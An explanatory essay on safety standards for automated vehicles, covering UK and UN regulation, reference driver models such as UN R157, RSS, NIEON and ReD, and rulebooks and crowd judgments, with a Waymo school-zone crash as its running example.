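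Of 89 responses, 24 favoured C, 22 favoured A and only 5 favoured B. The other 38 wanted a modified version or something else. Cycling UK suggested that a car should never drive in a way that would lose a learner points in a driving test. Transport for London wanted a higher standard than any of the three. Supporters of C, including Mobileye, thought it was a realistic goal, and several developers warned that a higher standard would delay the benefits.

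The Law Commissions saw a particular problem with comparing automated cars to the average human driver. When a drunk driver kills someone, society can blame and imprison the driver. An automated car that need only match the average may occasionally cause a crash as bad as a drunk driver's, and the regulator would have to treat that crash as an acceptable part of the scheme. The commissions regarded the choice of standard as a political judgment about which risks the public will accept, and left it to ministers.

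In the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Parliament then chose careful and competent human drivers as the comparison, rather than average ones. The Act requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety equal to or higher than that of careful and competent drivers, and for safer roads overall. The draft principles, published on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles*, take the lower of the two permitted levels, requiring cars to be at least equivalent to such drivers.

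The department gives several reasons for not setting a higher standard. Nobody has defined one, and the behaviours people suggested for it largely overlapped with ordinary careful driving. A higher standard might also demand more of makers than the UN rules do, and so delay cars that would make the roads safer. The lack of a definition is a weak reason, because the department admits that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. The risk of delay is a stronger reason, but how strong depends on how much better the cars turn out to be than current drivers.

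The draft describes careful driving through behaviours and sets no target for crash rates, partly because small fleets can't yet supply enough data to test one. Behaviours can also be examined before a car is approved. Members of the public in six workshops found it natural to describe good driving this way, and some suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. Britain's driving-test agency has helped adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact definition, arguably closer to the professional yardstick, under which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

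Several of the ten principles bear on the 24th Street decision:

- Principle 1 requires cars to obey traffic law, including speed limits.
- Principle 3 requires them to predict hazards as well as respond to them, and it covers potential hazards.
- Principle 4 asks them to adapt to road conditions and keep safe margins.
- Principle 7 asks for consideration around people at particular risk, including children.

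Under Principle 3, an assessor could criticise the taxi for its speed before the child appeared, even if its braking was perfect. But none of the principles gives a speed for passing a queue outside a school.

Principle 10 is less demanding. When a company compares its car with human drivers, the data should represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Such drivers could still be imprudent. A company could satisfy this wording with data from people who pass schools at the full legal limit.

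The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. A day later, the transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft in *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The trade association techUK, in an earlier comment on the British plans, doubted that a direct comparison with humans could be fully meaningful, because data on human driving are incomplete and rarely match the conditions in which a particular automated car drives.

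The statement was still a draft when MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November. Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* that the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that regulators will keep monitoring the cars once they are on the road. The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft sets no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate them. Lightwood (2025), in *Driverless Vehicles*, told Parliament that the government plans to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

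### The UN rules let makers explain their choice

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States among the supporters. The draft that the Department for Transport quoted a week earlier required safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", but only "as a general concept".

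Britain had proposed guidance on applying this concept in practice. Under its text of 31 May, summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), each maker would explain how it determines and applies the standard, taking national differences into account. A maker could use a *reference driver*, a model of how a specified human would respond in the same scene, or it could use behaviours, as the British draft principles do.

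On 24th Street, a reference-driver approach would produce a figure like Waymo's 14 mph, which others can check against the model's assumptions. Under a behaviour-based approach, an assessor would consider whether the car slowed for a foreseeable hazard. The two approaches could easily lead to opposite verdicts. A reference driver could also represent a prudent driver, but only if someone programs it to slow down before a child appears.

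A revised version of the guidance lets makers combine approaches and treats none as better than another. This is sensible while the methods are immature, but it gives the maker considerable influence over which human its car has to match. Much depends on whether approval authorities are willing to reject a weak explanation. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

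China backed the UN regulations and announced its own mandatory standard on 4 August 2026, to take effect on 1 July 2027. The Straits Times reported in *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that makers will have to ensure their systems can match the safety of human drivers. The article does not make clear which human drivers the ministry means.

### Judging each crash by a reasonable driver

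Koopman and the law professor William Widen want courts to compare an automated vehicle with a human driver whenever it causes a crash. The court would ask what an attentive, unimpaired, reasonable human driver would have done in the same situation to reduce the risk. The vehicle's driving would create liability only if the vehicle did less than that, and somebody would then have to pay, as a negligent human driver would.

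Koopman and Widen mainly argue that good overall figures can hide bad driving. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 10 of them children. An automated fleet replaces them and kills 50, 20 of them children. A regulator who compared only the totals would approve the fleet, but a court that examined the 20 children's deaths one by one might find that a reasonable driver would have slowed down in most of those cases. Koopman and Widen also think that liability gives companies a reason to keep fixing such faults after the overall figures look good.

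Such a court would have to consider the taxi's approach speed on 24th Street as well as its braking, because a reasonable driver also manages risk before an emergency.

Changing Lanes sets out several objections to holding automated cars to a standard of reasonable driving, along with replies. One objection is that "reasonable" is too vague to program. Two good bus drivers may pass the same school at different speeds, and people ordinarily look for fault only after something goes wrong, but engineers need to know beforehand what the car should do. The proposed reply is to write firm rules for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones during operating hours, roadworks and streets outside a stadium before a match. For everything else, a workable standard can develop over time, as it has for doctors and pilots.

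This reply is only partly convincing. The Santa Monica crash happened just beyond the end of a zone with such a rule. Firm rules help most where the danger is confined to the zone they cover, but children also go outside it. Human drivers already deal with the remaining vagueness, though a company can at least ask a regulator or a panel of experienced drivers about a street before sending thousands of cars down it.

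A second worry is hindsight, because once a child has been hit, anyone can say the car should have gone slower. Changing Lanes replies that in this case the warning signs were there beforehand. That is hard to dispute for the school and the hour, but less clear for the double-parked vehicles on its list. A court can also use the car's recordings to judge the decision only on what was known at the time. Human drivers leave no comparable record, so the test may be fairer to machines in this respect.

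Companies might also respond to the test by avoiding difficult streets. If each explanation a company gives after a crash becomes an expectation, and then grounds for a lawsuit, the safest business plan is to serve wide, empty roads after midnight. Changing Lanes suggests that regulators declare in advance that a bad outcome does not by itself imply fault. Koopman and Widen's test already works that way, since a car that drove as well as a reasonable person creates no liability. Still, a company can't be sure that a jury will agree, and one lost case could affect every car that runs the same software. Some avoidance may be desirable, such as when a taxi drops its passenger a short walk from a school at 8:30 instead of driving down the school's street.

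The last objection is that a higher standard leads to more deaths. While a company works on making its cars drive past schools more carefully, people who may be drunk or exhausted keep driving the miles those cars could have driven. Changing Lanes treats this as the hardest objection to dismiss, but replies that it would justify any system that beats the average, however it behaves around children. That is a good reason not to treat the average as sufficient, but people may still die because of the delay. The harm depends on when the standard applies. A regulator who demands careful driving before approval keeps cars off the road until they drive that carefully. Koopman and Widen's test applies after a crash, so a company whose cars are already much safer than the average can start operating and pay for the crashes in which a reasonable driver would have done better.

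## Models that calculate what a careful driver would have done

A court has to imagine what a reasonable driver would have done on 24th Street, but engineers try to calculate it. They run a reference driver model, such as the one that produced Waymo's 14 mph figure, in the same scene as the automated vehicle and compare the results.

These models appeal to regulators partly because crash statistics take a long time to build up. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that it is difficult to prove that a system has reached a target accident rate in each operational design domain. With a reference driver model, an evaluator can judge the system's behavior in a single scene before the car has carried a passenger. The value of that judgment depends on what the model's builders assumed about people and on when the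 simulation starts.

### Swapping the driver in a recorded scene

The usual method has five steps:

1. Analysts reconstruct the scene from video, radar or crash records, so that they know where everyone was at each instant and how fast they were moving.
2. They find the moment when the real driver or automated system began to react, and delete the reaction. The vehicle now carries on at a constant speed.
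3. They add the model, which takes control of the vehicle once its rules call for braking or steering.
4. They run the simulation and note whether the vehicle hits anything, and how fast it is going if it does.
5. They compare this result with the real one, using either the impact speed or an estimated risk of serious injury.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, used this method to test two of the models. They counted a driver as reacting as soon as the car was slowing by 0.2 m/s². They also kept the other vehicle on its original path whatever the simulated car did. That is reasonable for a second or two of emergency braking, but less so over a longer stretch of road, where people respond to the car coming towards them.

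The reconstruction can also go wrong, because analysts often reduce a scene to a few numbers, such as two speeds and a gap. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) criticises the main UN regulation in this area for adopting such simplifications without examining them. It tests them by running driver models through scenes recorded in real traffic and then through simplified versions of the same scenes.

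### The two drivers in UN Regulation 157

A UN forum approved that regulation, number 157, in 2021. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself along a motorway for part of a trip. The car must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the regulation provides two reference driver models to help decide which collisions are preventable. If the modelled driver crashes too, the collision counts as unpreventable.

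One of the test scenes is a *cut-in*, in which a slower car in the next lane moves across in front of the automated car. The simpler of the two models works from fixed reaction times:

- The other car may wander up to 0.375 m from the centre of its lane without causing any reaction.
- Once it goes further, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.
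- The driver brakes only if the two cars are less than 2 seconds from colliding at their current speeds.
- The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², which is hard braking.

If an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph) when a car travelling at 15 m/s cuts in, the gap closes at 10 m/s and shrinks by 11.5 m during the 1.15-second delay. Braking to match the other car's speed takes about another 9.5 m. The modelled driver therefore avoids a crash if the gap was more than about 21 m when the other car left its wandering zone. An automated car that crashed from a 25 m gap would fail this test, but a crash from 20 m would count as unpreventable under the regulation.

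The other model represents a driver who anticipates trouble. In UNECE's text of the regulation, this driver reacts when a slower car ahead is moving sideways towards the automated car's path and the gap is too short for comfortable braking. The driver brakes gently at first, at up to 4 m/s², and then harder, at up to 6 m/s², if a crash is close. In the example above, the anticipating driver could begin to slow down while the other car was still 85 m ahead, whereas the reaction-time driver would wait until the gap had shrunk to 20 m.

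Olleja and colleagues found no published test of either model on real emergencies, so they ran both on 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers as they drove. In each near-crash, a car cut in and the volunteer braked in time. If the volunteers had done nothing, 24 of the 38 would have been crashes.

The reaction-time model braked in 34 of the scenes. In 27 of those it braked later than the human had, and across all 34 its median braking time was half a second later than the human's. It crashed in three scenes that real people had survived. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly, and the model cannot react faster to a fast cut-in because it uses only the car's position in its lane and a fixed delay.

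The anticipating model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 scenes, and more than two seconds earlier in five. In one scene it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

An approval test would be too lenient if its model driver reacted too late, because it would allow crashes that a careful person would have avoided. The test could be too strict if the model braked too readily, since the model might then avoid crashes that no careful person could.

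The models were tested only on scenes where the human drivers avoided a crash. Leaving crashes out probably didn't make the volunteers look much better than they were, since only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they drove like average people or slightly worse. A careful and competent driver should therefore have reacted earlier than most of them. That is strong evidence against the reaction-time model, at least for sudden cut-ins. It is harder to say how much too early the anticipating model brakes, because nobody knows how early an ideal careful driver would brake.

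### A safe distance without a simulated human

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed by Mobileye, replaces prediction with worst-case assumptions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents it as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas, covering hitting someone from behind, cutting in recklessly, right of way, limited visibility, and the duty to avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

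The best-known formula gives the minimum safe gap behind another car in the same lane:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B

Here

- d is the minimum gap (zero if the formula gives a negative number);
- vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- b is the least the rear car will then brake;
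- B is the hardest the front car might brake.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop if it is accelerating when the front car brakes. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The minimum gap is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 m,

or about two seconds of driving. If the gap falls below this, the situation is "dangerous", and the rear car must respond by braking at b or harder once its response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. The proof is fairly simple. Two cars can't collide without first becoming too close, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room to stop.

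The proof is only as good as the numbers in it, and small changes to them matter a lot:

| Assumption | Minimum gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| As above | 40 m |
| Rear car will brake at 6 m/s² or more | 22 m |
| Front car might stop instantly | 65 m |
| Rear car is on an icy hill and can count on only 1 m/s² | 206 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this and want regulators to choose the values. If regulators set B very high, the guarantee covers almost everything the front car could do, but traffic stops flowing. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) makes a related objection about road conditions. If a car always kept the worst-case distance needed on icy hills, nobody would want to use it on a dry, flat road. The paper proposes dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, each with its own limits and proof.

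IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the minimum set of reasonable assumptions about other road users that a safety model should include, such as how fast they might be going and how hard they might brake. It does not set values for them, so two companies can both follow the standard and their vehicles can still keep very different distances from other road users.

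One clear advantage of RSS over a simulated human who only reacts is that it can be used to identify a mistake before anything has gone wrong. Following too closely, for instance, already breaks the rule. In principle, RSS can also be used to fault a car for passing a hidden space too fast, but someone first has to specify what might come out of that space. Suppose a car starts braking after 0.3 seconds and slows at 7 m/s². If the rule assumes that a child could step out 5 m ahead, the car can pass at up to about 15 mph. If the child could step out 3 m ahead, the limit is between 10 and 11 mph. If the rule assumes no minimum distance, the car can't pass. The formula doesn't determine which of these assumptions is reasonable outside a school.

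### Timing a reaction from the moment of surprise

Waymo's main reference driver has been NIEON, a model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, a 2022 blog post, explains how NIEON handles reaction time. A laboratory researcher can time a reaction from the moment a light comes on, but danger in traffic often develops gradually, so it isn't obvious when a driver should have begun to react.

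NIEON measures response time from the moment events first violate the driver's expectations, which Waymo calls the onset of surprise. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the response as a build-up of surprising evidence that the driver needs to act. The modelled driver reacts fast if a lead car suddenly brakes hard, because the evidence builds quickly, but takes longer if a car drifts slowly out of its lane. Because its response time isn't fixed, NIEON avoids the flaw that caused the UN model's three crashes.

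The answer also depends on what the modelled driver expected. A child running out from a queue of cars is a complete surprise on an ordinary street, but someone driving past a school at drop-off time might half expect it and recognise the danger sooner. Waymo's post about the Santa Monica crash gives the 14 mph result without the reaction time or expectations behind it, so outsiders can't tell which of these drivers the company modelled.

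### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, an SAE technical paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues published in April 2026, is the main published comparison between NIEON and Waymo's own system. They reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had over ten years in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a taxi service, and put Waymo's system in the place of the driver who had to respond to somebody else's sudden mistake. They left out crashes in which that driver was hit from behind.

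For the comparison, the researchers ran NIEON in the 16 cases in which Waymo's system still ended up in a conflict.

| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON made five of its six remaining collisions less severe. Waymo's advantage over NIEON is larger in injury risk than in collision count, since Waymo's system left 7% of the original injury risk and NIEON left 16%.

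Sixteen scenes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's system had the lower injury risk in every event, but this can only be true of the six that NIEON failed to prevent. If Waymo's system did at least as well in every scene, the two differed on whether a collision happened in only two scenes, and a coin toss would favor Waymo in both one time in four. Waymo also built both the system and the human model it was compared with. The figures are older than the publication date suggests. Waymo released them in 2022, so they describe software more than three years older than the software driving on 24th Street.

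The result is still informative because NIEON is a demanding benchmark for emergency responses. Scanlon and colleagues describe it as a consistently attentive driver who "does not exist in the human population", so a system that matches it probably reacts better than most people do.

Waymo also uses NIEON to help decide whether its software is good enough. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes a large set of simulated emergencies in which the model is part of the pass mark. In each one, another road user starts a conflict that calls for urgent evasive action.

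### The part of the drive that NIEON copies

Safety researchers distinguish *conflict avoidance*, which means staying out of dangerous situations, from *collision avoidance*, which means preventing a crash once a dangerous situation has arisen. Slowing down for a queue outside a school is conflict avoidance, while braking hard when a child appears is collision avoidance.

NIEON measures only collision avoidance. Scanlon and colleagues write that the model "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the system under test. If the taxi had entered the conflict at 30 mph, the modelled human would have too, so the comparison can't show that a car was going too fast.

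Comparing a system with NIEON can also hide good driving. In an earlier study of the Chandler crashes, Waymo's system prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let a car ahead turn left. The comparison leaves out these successes because no conflict took place. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) that simulated scenario tests in general share this bias towards collision avoidance and lack an overall measure of good driving.

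Some arithmetic shows how much the starting speed matters. What follows is an illustration and not a reconstruction of the crash. It uses Waymo's rounded speeds and assumes that both the taxi and the modelled human brake at a steady 7 m/s². The distance needed to slow from one speed to another is the difference between their squares, divided by twice the braking rate. In metres per second, 17 mph is 7.60, 14 mph is 6.26 and 6 mph is 2.68, so

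taxi, 17 to 6 mph: (7.60² − 2.68²) ÷ 14 ≈ 3.6 m

human, 17 to 14 mph: (7.60² − 6.26²) ÷ 14 ≈ 1.3 m.

The modeled human driver begins braking 2.3 m later than the taxi, a delay of about 0.3 seconds at 7.60 m/s. That delay accounts for the whole difference between the human's impact speed of 14 mph and the taxi's 6 mph.

If the same human driver, with the same 0.3-second delay, arrives at 12 mph (5.36 m/s) and has the same 3.6 m available, the car covers 1.6 m before the brakes come on, which leaves 2.0 m. Braking to a full stop from 12 mph takes just over 2.0 m, so the car reaches the child at about 2 mph.

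| Speed on arrival | Impact with the taxi's reaction | Impact with the modelled human's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | None | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | None | 2 mph |
| 10 mph | None | None |

A human who arrived at about 13 mph would have hit the child at the same 6 mph as the taxi did, despite reacting more slowly, and one who arrived at a lower speed would have done better. Waymo's comparison therefore favours the taxi only if a careful driver would also have been going faster than about 13 mph, and NIEON does not model what speed a careful driver would have chosen.

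The impact speeds in the table don't depend on the choice of 7 m/s², because weaker brakes would lengthen all the distances and the delay in the same proportion. The calculation also assumes that the taxi braked as soon as the child came into view. If it took a moment to respond, the total distance was longer than 3.6 m, and the slower human would have had even more room. But the calculation, like the earlier estimate for a taxi doing 15 mph, assumes that a slower car would have met the child at the same place.

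### ReD and the speed it prefers

In 2026 Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON that it developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person reacts. ReD also models which manoeuvre the person chooses and how they adjust it as the situation changes. Schumann, Engström and colleagues published the underlying research in Nature Communications as *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026). Four of the seven authors work at Waymo.

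Active inference is a theory from neuroscience. It treats behaviour as an attempt to keep surprise low over time, where "surprise" includes landing in situations one doesn't want to be in. The modelled driver prefers to hold a chosen speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, keep a safe margin and, above all, not crash. The model goes through the same cycle every 0.2 seconds:

1. It estimates where the other vehicle is and how it is moving, from how large it looks and how fast it is growing in the driver's view. Like a person, the modelled driver can't detect very slow growth.
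2. It generates many possible futures for the other vehicle. At first these lean towards law-abiding behaviour, but the model drops that bias once the other driver starts breaking the rules.
3. It works out how badly the current plan fits those futures, and adds the result to a running total.
4. If the total reaches a threshold, it searches through a limited number of new plans and picks the best one it finds. Otherwise it continues with the old plan.

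The running total follows a short formula,

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ + λεₜ,

where E is the accumulated evidence that the plan is failing, ε is the surprise at the current step and λ sets how quickly the evidence builds up. The modelled driver makes a new plan when E reaches 1.

In one simulation, a car ahead starts to brake while both cars are travelling at 15 m/s. The modelled driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds to gather enough evidence, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot to the brake pedal. The driver responds in a total of 1.4 seconds and stops safely.

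Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of emergency. In the first, which they simulated 896 times, the car ahead braked. The model's response times rose with the gap between the cars, much as in earlier studies of human drivers, and it braked harder in more urgent cases.

In the next test, an oncoming car crossed into the driver's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle. Most people in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds avoided the car at the steep and shallow angles but hit it at the medium angle, where they couldn't tell which way it would go. The model did the same, crashing in about 82% of the medium-angle runs. It matched people's steering less closely, typically starting to steer at least half a second later than they did in the shallow case.

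The researchers had adjusted the model by hand to fit those two scenarios, so the last test was the most important. It used a Canadian simulator study in which a car turned right into the driver's path without giving way. With no further adjustment, the model's median response times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of the human ones, and it crashed often in the version where people did. This is much better evidence than Olleja and colleagues found for either of the UN models, though it comes from 26 human responses in each of two versions of a single scene.

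Waymo calls ReD a "careful, competent human driver benchmark", but the tests show that it behaves like the people in the simulators, including when those people crash. When Schumann and colleagues let the model evaluate ten times as many plans, its crash rate in the medium incursion fell from 82% to 52%, so part of its realism comes from its limited planning. A model of human behaviour should reproduce such limits. But an average simulator participant is not necessarily a careful driver, and a car that merely matched ReD in the medium incursion would usually crash.

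Waymo also says that ReD can show how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict, which would fill the gap that NIEON leaves. The paper doesn't demonstrate this. Each of its three scenarios begins with another vehicle about to do something dangerous, and the model's preferred speed is the speed at which it starts. If ReD started at 17 mph on 24th Street with the published settings, its preferred speed would be 17 mph. Slowing to 12 mph would put it about four and a half standard deviations below that speed, and without a visible threat, little in the model would favor slowing down.

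The paper has other gaps that matter for this crash. All the other road users in its tests are vehicles. Schumann and colleagues say the model still needs a way to represent how people perceive movement across their path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. They also leave a fuller treatment of several road users hidden behind an obstacle to future work. ReD improves on NIEON's account of an emergency, but as published it can't be used to judge the taxi's approach speed.

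The approach could probably be extended to do so. An earlier model from the same research dealt with driving around obstacles that block the view, where slowing down or moving over can reveal what is behind them. Waymo has released ReD's research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers could try this. They would need to start the simulation earlier, perhaps as the taxi turned onto 24th Street, and let the modelled driver choose a speed.

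They would also need to decide how likely a hidden child is and how much delay is worth accepting to protect one. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, point out that the UN models don't face this problem because they cover only emergencies in which everybody benefits if the car brakes well. Approaching a crosswalk with a limited view is harder to model because pedestrians and drivers want different things. The numbers the researchers chose for 24th Street would largely determine whether 17 mph counted as careful.

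## When rules conflict and experts disagree

Two research teams could choose different numbers for 24th Street. One team might accept more delay to protect a hidden child, so its modelled driver passes the queue at 10 mph, while the other team's driver passes at 13. Both speeds may be correct, because many real decisions have a range of correct actions.

That range is the *permissible set*, the available actions that an informed and careful judge could defend given what could be known at the time. An action is outside the set if some alternative is better on any reasonable view of what matters. Jackson's doctor has only one permissible choice, drug A. On 24th Street the set might run from 8 to 14 mph, in which case 17 mph would be wrong even though no single speed is the only right one. The Bolam test protects doctors on similar grounds.

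Disagreement among judges doesn't prove that an action is permissible. The judges may hold different, defensible views, but one may also have missed a detail, such as a crossing guard, or a judge's verdicts may vary from day to day. A driving instructor who approves of the driving in a video clip on Monday might reject it on Thursday.

Showing each judge the same clips twice helps to separate inconsistency from a real difference of view. Suppose two instructors each accept a borderline clip 80% of the time, more or less at random. Each will repeat their own earlier verdict with probability

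0.8² + 0.2² = 68%,

and they will agree with each other equally often. If each repeats their own verdicts 95% of the time but agrees with the other only 68% of the time, they probably have different standards. Averaging more verdicts reduces the random part. It can't settle how much delay a child's safety is worth.

### Breaking a rule for a good reason

Traffic rules don't always settle such arguments, because following them is neither necessary nor sufficient for driving well. A driver may be right to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down car, and may be wrong to pass a school at exactly the speed limit. The British Highway Code warns that a limit "doesn't mean it's safe to drive at this speed in all conditions".

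*Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) examines when an automated car should be allowed to speed or mount the kerb. It draws on responses to an earlier Law Commission consultation, which were split on both questions. Some respondents would never let a car speed, partly because they thought any tolerance would become the new limit. Others would allow it briefly, perhaps for 5 or 10 seconds at most, to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrives. Most would let a car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, a small majority to let an ambulance through, and about a third to keep traffic moving.

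An exception is harder to program than the rule it modifies. The car has to recognise an emergency, compare the risks of obeying and disobeying the rule, and check that the pavement is clear. Engineers can't list every such situation. Human drivers can make exceptions partly because the police don't see most minor breaches and overlook others, whereas an automated car records every breach it commits. Other road users also need to be able to predict what the car will do.

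Reed and colleagues want legislators, after public consultation, to define "ethical goal functions", formulas that score a car's options by how well they serve society's values. The car would choose the option with the highest score. This would at least stop each manufacturer from settling the trade-offs privately. But legislators would have to specify exactly how much weight to give, say, danger to people on the pavement against delay to an ambulance, and the consultation responses suggest that people would struggle to agree on this.

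### Ranking the rules

A *rulebook* needs less information, because its designers only have to rank rules by priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea for the self-driving company nuTonomy in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule has a score for how badly a drive breaks it. The better of two drives is the one whose most important broken rule ranks lower. If that rule is the same for both, the drive that breaks it less badly is better.

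Here is a small invented rulebook for a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle, with the most important rule first:

1. Don't hit anyone.
2. Stay at least 1.5 m from people on the road.
3. Get past the obstruction.
4. Don't cross a solid line.

| Option | Rule broken | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the line and pass wide when the road is clear | 4 | Best |
| Wait behind the vehicle | 3 | Middle |
| Squeeze past without crossing the line, close to the stranded driver | 2 | Worst |

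If the designers swapped rules 3 and 4, waiting would come first, and the car would sit there until a tow truck arrived.

Designers can also leave rules unranked. In a six-rule example in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the top two rules are "incomparable", meaning that neither has priority over the other. If one drive breaks only the first and another breaks only the second, the rulebook doesn't rank either drive above the other. Both drives may be permissible, or the designers may not have decided yet how to rank the rules.

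A rulebook also compares complete drives, including their outcomes. If the child had stayed behind the Suburban, a rulebook like the one above would have ranked passing at 17 mph and passing at 12 equally. Because she ran out, it ranks a drive that hit her below one that didn't. To judge the approach speed without hindsight, someone would have to apply the rulebook to many possible futures and decide how much weight to give each.

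### Asking experienced drivers

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested a rulebook against public opinion. The team, mostly from the self-driving company Motional, simulated 92 traffic scenarios with several ways of driving through each. They recruited 65 people online, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, to watch pairs of videos and pick the more reasonable drive. The 1,682 pairs received an average of about 24 verdicts each. Experts had already written the rulebook's 14 rules without seeing the data. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users ranked first, and staying in lane ranked near the bottom.

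The rulebook had no preference in 118 pairs. In the rest, it matched the crowd's combined preference 78.9% of the time. The median annotator matched that preference 84.1% of the time, but this figure is slightly inflated because the annotators' own votes counted toward the combined preference. The rulebook's result is good for a short list of rules written in advance.

The annotators often disagreed. In 763 pairs (45%), more than nine in ten chose the same drive, but in 180 pairs (11%) the split was no wider than 60 to 40. Helou and colleagues added a simple trained model to decide the pairs that the rulebook did not rank. The combination matched the majority's choice 87% of the time in the clearest group and 57% in the most divided one. The 57% isn't much of a failure, because the annotators were themselves almost evenly split on those pairs. Both drives were probably permissible in many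 of them, although unclear videos may also have divided people.

One pair of videos showed a weakness of strict rankings. In the first, the car went slightly onto the wrong side of the road, and in the second it passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook gave priority to staying on the correct side, so it ranked the close pass higher. All 14 annotators preferred the first drive. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a breach of a higher rule when it falls below a threshold learned from data.

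In another pair, the car hit a pedestrian in one video and another vehicle in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable. The other five probably made a mistake, since the videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened. But two of the models the team trained on the crowd's preferences also chose hitting the pedestrian. One of them matched the crowd 82.3% of the time overall, more often than the rulebook did. An overall agreement score can hide a terrible choice because it counts every mismatch equally.

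The recruitment rule also limits what the crowd's opinion can show. Everyone who voted was an experienced driver, so people who only ever walk had no say in how close a car may come to a pedestrian.

### Majority votes, adjudication and kappa

The simplest way to combine verdicts is a majority vote. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right

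0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90%

of the time. The gain disappears if they all make the same mistakes. A vote also turns a defensible minority view into an "error" once someone records only the winning answer.

In *adjudication*, another expert reviews the disputed cases and each side's reasons, then decides. This works well when a reviewer has overlooked a fact, such as a child visible for half a second at the edge of the picture. When the dispute is about values, the adjudicator may only be adding another opinion with extra authority, so the original verdicts are worth keeping alongside the final one.

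Researchers usually report how often reviewers agreed, but the raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two reviewers each watch 100 clips of cars passing schools:

| | B says acceptable | B says careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A says acceptable** | 88 | 5 |
| **A says careless** | 5 | 2 |

They agree on 90 clips. But each of them accepts 93% of clips, so they would agree often even if they gave their verdicts at random in those proportions. The expected agreement by chance is

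0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 0.87.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far the reviewers got beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.23 is low. It reflects a real problem here, because at least one reviewer called 12 of the clips careless and the reviewers agreed on only two of those. If each had accepted about half the clips, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

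Some people object that kappa is lower when one answer is rare, even if reviewers agree just as often. The objection is fair, and publishing the full table of counts mostly addresses it. Neither kappa nor the counts measure whether the reviewers were right.

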